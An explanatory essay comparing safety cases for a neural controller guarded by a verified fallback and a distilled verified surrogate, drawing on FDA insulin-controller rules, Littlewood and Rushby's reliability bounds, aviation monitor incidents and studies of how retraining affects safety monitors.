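In a closed-loop insulin system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, a controller calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it. Too much insulin can lower glucose enough to cause unconsciousness or death. Too little insulin for several hours can cause a different emergency, so the pump can safely stay off only for a limited time.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first interoperable controller of this kind, Control-IQ, in 2019. "Interoperable" means that it can work with separately authorised sensors and pumps. The FDA created a device category for such controllers with its own special controls, which are conditions that every product in the category must meet. They require:

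- clinical data that represent the intended patients and uses;
- specifications for the compatible sensors and pumps;
- reliable and secure communication between the devices;
- safe treatment if communication fails;
- a study of whether patients can use the system correctly.

The FDA also reviews the software. For a controller whose failure could cause death or serious injury, it expects a hazard analysis, requirements, architecture, detailed design, test results and a list of known defects.

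This category depends on what the controller does, not on its algorithm, so replacing a network with a tree would leave the same special controls in place. A short tree would be easier to describe and test. A proof that the tree never orders a dangerous dose would be useful evidence about the software, but it couldn't replace the clinical data, because the proof depends on a model of the patient and a person's response to insulin changes with exercise, illness and meals.

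The FDA accepts some evidence from models. In 2008, it accepted a simulator of people with type 1 diabetes, developed by the universities of Virginia and Padua, as a substitute for animal trials of closed-loop controllers. Human trials still followed, and the one behind Control-IQ's authorisation included 168 people and lasted six months.

A verified fallback around a neural insulin controller would need to account for insulin already in the body. For example, a patient might have a glucose level of 130 milligrams per decilitre and 2 units of insulin still to act. If each unit lowers the level by 40, then without food it would fall to about 130 − 2 × 40 = 50, which is dangerously low. Stopping the pump would not remove the insulin already delivered. The monitor therefore has to reject a dose early enough that stopping the pump can still keep the patient safe, and it has to allow for errors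 in the sensor and the patient model.

The special control on lost communication already requires a kind of fallback, such as a return to a preset insulin rate, but it addresses missing data, not a bad dose from an unproved network. The special controls don't establish that a verified fallback would reduce the evidence required for the network, so a manufacturer would have to discuss this with the FDA about its device.

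US law also allows the FDA to approve certain future changes in advance. Congress added this power in December 2022, and the FDA published final guidance for AI-enabled software in December 2024. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan that describes the planned changes, explains how engineers will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

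For a distilled insulin tree, the plan might allow engineers to adjust thresholds using new patient data while keeping the same inputs and maximum dose. They would rerun the safety proof and test the revised tree on patient records withheld from training. They could release it under the plan only if the proof succeeded and the tree met limits fixed in advance for both high and low glucose.

A neural controller can have a plan too, but its acceptance tests would rely more on statistics. The legal power covers medical devices generally, so the tree could still have a plan if the FDA treated it as ordinary software. A change outside the plan, such as extending the controller to much younger children, could require a new application and new clinical data.

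## Which option has the stronger safety case, at approval and after a change?

A safety case is a written argument that a product is safe enough for a stated use. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe it as claims, evidence and the argument that connects them. The top claim specifies an accident and how rare it must be. Engineers divide it into smaller claims until they can support each one directly with a proof, a test or an inspection. A finished case for one part, such as the motor, can serve as evidence in the case for the whole scooter. Reviewers look for defeaters, which are facts that would make a claim false or stop its evidence from supporting it.

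### Both arguments for the pendulum

Zhu and colleagues proved a three-branch program safe on the 23° pendulum task. The program can be the only controller or a fallback for the network.

| | Surrogate alone | Network with verified fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The pendulum never leans more than 23° | The pendulum never leans more than 23° |
| Supporting claims | Every run starts in the safe set. The program's torque never takes the pendulum out of it. The installed code computes the same torque as the verified program. | Every run starts in the safe set. The monitor rejects any torque that could take the pendulum out of it. After a rejection, the switch sends the fallback's torque in time. That torque keeps the pendulum in the set. The installed code matches the verified design. The network can't interfere with the protective software. |
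| Evidence | Safety proof, checks of the compiled code, tests on the scooter | The same, plus proofs or tests of the monitor and switch, timing measurements, and tests with deliberately bad network commands |
| Assumptions | The equations of motion are accurate, and the rider's weight, pushes and sensor errors stay within the assumed ranges | The same |
| Defeaters | A mistyped coefficient, a rider who is too heavy, a slipped angle sensor | Any of those, plus a monitor that accepts a bad torque, a switch that sticks, or a network that uses up the processor's time |

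Anything that defeats the argument for the surrogate also defeats the argument for the protected network, which has several other weak points. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) makes a similar argument for a learned sensor with guards around it. The guards must detect when the machine may be leaving its permitted region, and a recovery action must bring it back. The guards need more assurance than the sensor, so the template keeps machine learning out of them, partly because learned guards might be impossible to verify. A distilled fallback goes against that advice, although its proof shows that it can be verified.

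The table omits one advantage of the protected network. If the proof contains an undiscovered mistake, the surrogate has no fallback, whereas the network would still have kept the pendulum upright in most runs. Weighing that advantage against the extra weak points requires estimating probabilities.

### Multiplying a failure rate by a doubt

In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) worked out how to combine a complicated component that sometimes fails with a simple one that may never fail. The problem came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code and was allowed to fail in at most 1 in 1,000 emergencies. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby call such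 a component "possibly perfect", where "perfect" means that it would never cause or permit the accident in question, however long it ran.

On the scooter, the network is the complicated component. The possibly perfect one is the monitor, switch and fallback together. There are four cases:

| | Protection has no flaw | Protection has a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone would stay safe | No accident | No accident |
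| Network alone would fail | No accident | Accident assumed |

The assumption in the last cell is deliberately pessimistic, because flawed protection might still catch some of the network's failures. It gives an upper limit:

```
P(accident in a run)  ≤  P(network alone would fail) × P(protection has a flaw)
```

Engineers can't normally multiply the failure rates of two components like this, because two ordinary programs tend to fail in the same difficult situations. But a design flaw is present either in all runs, easy or hard, or in none. Once the two probabilities are known, a network failure in one run doesn't change the probability that the protection has a flaw.

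Take the 6% failure rate of Zhu and colleagues' pendulum network, and suppose that engineers put the chance of a flaw in the protection at 1%. Littlewood and Rushby consider anything from 1% down to 0.01% credible for a well-verified simple component, so this is the cautious end of their range. The limit is then:

```
0.06 × 0.01  =  0.0006  =  0.06% of runs
```

The surrogate alone has no second component. If q is the share of runs in which a flawed surrogate would cause an accident, the calculation is:

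```
P(accident in a run)  =  P(surrogate has a flaw) × q  =  0.01 × q
```

A limit of 0.06% combines a 99% chance of no accidents from this cause with a 1% chance that as many as 6% of runs end in one. Every scooter of one model runs the same software, so the same case applies to all of them, and neither result can be used to predict how many accidents will happen. An authority may reasonably care more about the 1% chance than about the average of up to six accidents in every 10,000 runs.

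### When each option comes out ahead

With these numbers, everything depends on q:

| Share of runs in which a flawed surrogate fails (q) | Surrogate alone | Network with fallback, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 0.06% |
| 20% | 0.2% | 0.06% |
| 6% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.06% |

The surrogate has the lower figure if its flaw would cause failures less often than the network fails. Some real flaws very rarely cause failures. König and colleagues' deepest cart-pole tree failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starts, and a 1% chance of a flaw like that adds almost nothing to the risk. By contrast, a plus sign typed for a minus sign in the torque formula would make the scooter fall over every time. Tests would reveal that immediately, so the flaws that matter in service are mostly those that rarely cause failures.

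The protected network's figure is an upper limit, so the comparison slightly favors the surrogate. If flawed protection still caught nine in ten of the network's failures, the network's figure would be 0.006%, and the surrogate's would be lower only if q were below 0.6%.

Testing the finished product narrows the gap further. Suppose the surrogate completes 1,000 random runs without a failure. A controller that failed in 0.3% of runs would have about a 5% chance of doing that, so 0.3% is a reasonable limit for q, and 0.01 × 0.003 gives 0.003%. But Zhu and colleagues' protected network also completed 1,000 runs without a failure, so the same reasoning gives 0.003% for it too.

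This calculation gives nearly the same result for both products once they have passed the same tests. The remaining difference is the chance of a flaw, and the protected network has more parts that could contain one. The network's own record adds real evidence only if it is much longer than the surrogate's. For a network known to fail in 1 of 100,000 runs, the limit would be 0.00001%, and the surrogate would need a comparable record to match it.

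### Where the calculation breaks down

The 1% has to cover the chance of a flaw anywhere in the protective system, including a proof that starts from a wrong requirement. If the monitor, the switch and the fallback each have a 1% chance of a flaw, the total could be as high as 3%, which raises the limit to 0.18%. If engineers know the monitor is faulty, the chance of a flaw is 100% and the limit is the network's own 6%.

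The calculation also assumes that the protection does no harm in runs where the network would have stayed safe. That is reasonable for a reactor, where an unnecessary shutdown costs money but leaves the plant in a safe state. A balancing scooter has no safe state while someone is riding it, so a flawed fallback that takes over needlessly and pushes the wrong way causes an accident. If it did this in 2% of the runs that the network would have completed safely, it would add about 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.02%, for a total of 0.08%.

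Littlewood and Rushby treat needless interventions as a separate risk, with a separate probability that the monitor has a flaw that could cause them. If such an intervention is dangerous, they suggest that this probability may have to be as low as one in a million. Engineers can relax this to about one in a thousand if extensive testing shows that even a flawed monitor would rarely raise a false alarm. The risk is greatest where the fallback acts often, as on Zhu and colleagues' oscillator task, because a flawed fallback then has many chances to do damage.

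Errors that affect both components, such as a simulator with too much tyre grip, are harder to deal with. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for the probability of such a common cause, and assume that if there is one, the system is certain to fail:

```
P(accident)  ≤  C + (1 − C) × P(network fails) × P(protection has a flaw)
```

In their example, the complicated component fails once in 1,000 demands, the simple one has a 1% chance of a flaw, and C is 1 in 100,000. The total is about 2 in 100,000, and half of it comes from C. Improving both components to 1 in 10,000 would cut their product to 1 in 100 million, but the total still couldn't fall below the 1 in 100,000 from C. British guidance for civil nuclear systems recommends that assessors accept no claim below 1 in 100,000 for common causes.

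For the scooter, a 0.1% chance of a shared modelling error would raise the limit from 0.06% to about 0.16%. The figure for the surrogate alone would also rise, to about 0.1% + 0.01 × q, because its proof uses the same model. Improving the scooter model might therefore strengthen either safety case more than changing the architecture would.

The 6% also depends on its test conditions, which were simulated runs with a particular pendulum and range of starting states. Littlewood and Rushby require test cases to occur with the same probabilities as in real operation. The network may fail at a very different rate for a rider who uses the scooter on cobbles.

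### Guard the network or remove it?

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that engineers should treat learned components as untrusted black boxes and check them from outside while the machine runs. They call this "safe use of AI" and contrast it with "safe AI", which means making the learned component itself trustworthy. They think safe AI is intrinsically difficult and usually gives little credible assurance. They also want defence in depth, so that no single failure can cause an accident.

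This is a strong argument against shipping the network alone, but it helps less in choosing between guarding the network and removing it. Bloomfield and Rushby distrust learned components because nobody knows exactly how they work, and they accept that engineers can assure traditional software because engineers know how that software works. A three-branch program with a proof is much closer to traditional software than to a black box. A manufacturer that uses a network only to find such a program has arguably also used AI safely.

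The surrogate's safety case is weaker on defence in depth, because a single mistake in one program could cause a fall. The manufacturer could add an independent safeguard, such as a speed limiter, but then the surrogate would have a monitor and a switch too.

The best argument for a single controller is that protective mechanisms sometimes create danger. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge in their longer report that checking and recovery add complexity and can introduce failures. Littlewood and Rushby describe two such incidents on aircraft with conventional software.

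The logic that selects computers and filters alarms can make a backup computer and an independent monitor useless. This happened in February 2005 on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London. Two of its engines stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers were responsible for pumping it across, and the aircraft used whichever one it rated healthier. Both had known faults, and the selected one could not send commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer suppressed its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed, probably to avoid false alarms. The crew declared an emergency and landed in Amsterdam.

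The other incident involved American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled repeatedly in May 1997. A monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor did what its designers specified, so proving that its code met the specification would not have helped. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong design for that function, although they favour monitors for many others.

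A scooter controlled by the surrogate alone has no health rating that could be wrong and no alarm that could go off at a bad moment. Its manufacturer also learns more from ordinary use. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the pendulum's fallback issued 65 of 5 million commands, so even a long service record would provide little evidence about it. The surrogate issues every command, so each uneventful hour is evidence about the software on which the safety case depends. Littlewood and Rushby cite a result that as a failure-free record grows, assessors should increasingly attribute it to the software having no faults rather than to a very low failure rate.

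Aviation also offers a precedent. Software developed to the highest levels of DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, has long performed functions that must fail no more than about once in a billion hours, and Littlewood and Rushby think experience has justified this. But they also report that a team of certification experts from Europe and the Americas doubted whether any amount of careful development could give enough confidence in a complex program, and suggested diverse backups or simple design. A small surrogate has a simple design, though a tree with thousands of nodes would be hard to call simple.

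### What a later change invalidates

The two options differ in how much of the safety case a change affects:

| Change or discovery | Surrogate alone | Network with verified fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers retrain the network | Nothing to redo unless they distil a new surrogate | No new safety proof, but new tests of the network's failure rate, timing and overrides |
| A change to the machine stays within the ranges in the proof | No new proof, but evidence that the ranges still hold | The same, plus new tests of the network |
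| A change to the machine goes beyond those ranges | New closed-loop proof, and perhaps a new surrogate | New proof of the fallback and safe set, and a new prediction model for the monitor |
| The network fails from some state | Nothing to redo, but worth testing the surrogate from that state | No new proof if the protection handles that state |
| The verified program fails from some state | Repair and new proof | Repair, new proof, new safe set and a new check in the monitor |

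The surrogate's advantage is least clear when the network is retrained. The product doesn't contain the network, so the safety case stands, but the customer doesn't benefit from the improvement. To pass it on, the manufacturer has to distil the network again, prove the new program safe and repeat the code tests. With a fallback, the manufacturer can install the retrained network directly, and the fallback's proof still holds because it doesn't depend on the network. Engineers still have to check that the new network leaves enough processor time for the monitor and doesn't trigger many more overrides than the old one.

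That advantage depends on the monitor having a complete proof. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) studied a monitor without such a proof. They trained a network to drive a car in a simulated town and saved five versions as training progressed. Each version drove the same 2,400 test trips. They then replayed the trips with a conventional monitor that used laser measurements to brake for obstacles. By design, the monitor could prevent crashes but not cause them.

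With twice the usual number of vehicles on the road, two of the versions compared like this:

| | Earlier network | Later network |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per kilometre without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of crashes that the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per kilometre with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

More training made the network 26% safer on its own but made the car with the monitor 18% more dangerous. The later network had learned to avoid many of the situations the monitor handled well, so a larger share of its remaining mistakes were ones the monitor couldn't correct in time. An engineer who assumed the monitor still prevented the same share of crashes would have underestimated the later car's crash rate by 39%, averaged over all traffic conditions.

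These cars crashed far more often than any real product would, and Terrosi and colleagues use the result to show that the effect can happen, not to estimate how common it is. They conclude that engineers need to reassess the whole system each time the network changes. The effect doesn't change the Littlewood and Rushby limit, which is calculated as if a flawed monitor caught nothing. Because this monitor is known to miss crashes, the limit is just the network's own crash rate, which fell from 0.69 to 0.51. Both protected cars had crash rates well below it. The effect is a problem for arguments that assume an imperfect monitor has a fixed success rate.

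According to *Transfer Assurance*, current practice would require a full assessment and a new safety case for every retrained model, since even a small change in the training data can affect a model unpredictably. The paper recommends matching the assessment effort to the size of the change. *Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components* proposes a partly automated way to find which parts of a safety argument a change affects, and considers repeated updates impractical without such a method. Zheng and colleagues recommend keeping the written assumptions about a learned component under version control, so that they change along with the model, its training data and its operating conditions.

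Changing the machine affects both options in much the same way. If the manufacturer fits a heavier battery and the total weight exceeds the range covered by the proof, the old safe set no longer guarantees anything, whether the program is the only controller or the fallback. The same applies if the safety limits change. Zhu and colleagues tested this by tightening the pendulum's angle limit from 90° to 30° and its angular velocity limit from 90° to 30° per second. They kept the network, distilled a new program and found a new invariant. Without protection, the old network broke the new limits in 41 of 1,000 runs. The new program prevented all 41 failures and overrode 414 of 5 million decisions.

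In their experience, finding a new program was much easier than training a new network. A manufacturer that ships only the surrogate can also find a new program instead of retraining, but only if it has kept the network. A manufacturer that "discards" the network should therefore leave it out of the product but keep the file.

A counterexample has more serious consequences for the verified program than for the protected network. The safety case for the protected network already allows for the network failing from some states, so engineers only need to confirm that the fallback takes over in time. If the verified program fails, Littlewood and Rushby hold that the claim of perfection is lost and the manufacturer must replace the whole component. They allow repairs earlier in development, so a loop like VESPA's, which retrains a tree on its own counterexamples, belongs before the final assessment.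 A tree repaired after that assessment is a new component and needs its own proof and tests.

Until the replacement is ready, someone has to decide whether the scooters already sold can stay in use. The chance of a flaw is now 100%, so the surrogate's accident rate is q. The upper limit on the protected network's accident rate rises to the network's own 6%, plus any harm the faulty fallback does. If the counterexample is a rare case, the surrogate may still be safe enough to use with a restriction, such as refusing to start in the states that lead to the failure. If the cause is a wrong assumption about the machine, engineers can't trust the proof under either option, and the network's record is useful only if it comes from real scooters rather than a simulator with the same wrong assumption.
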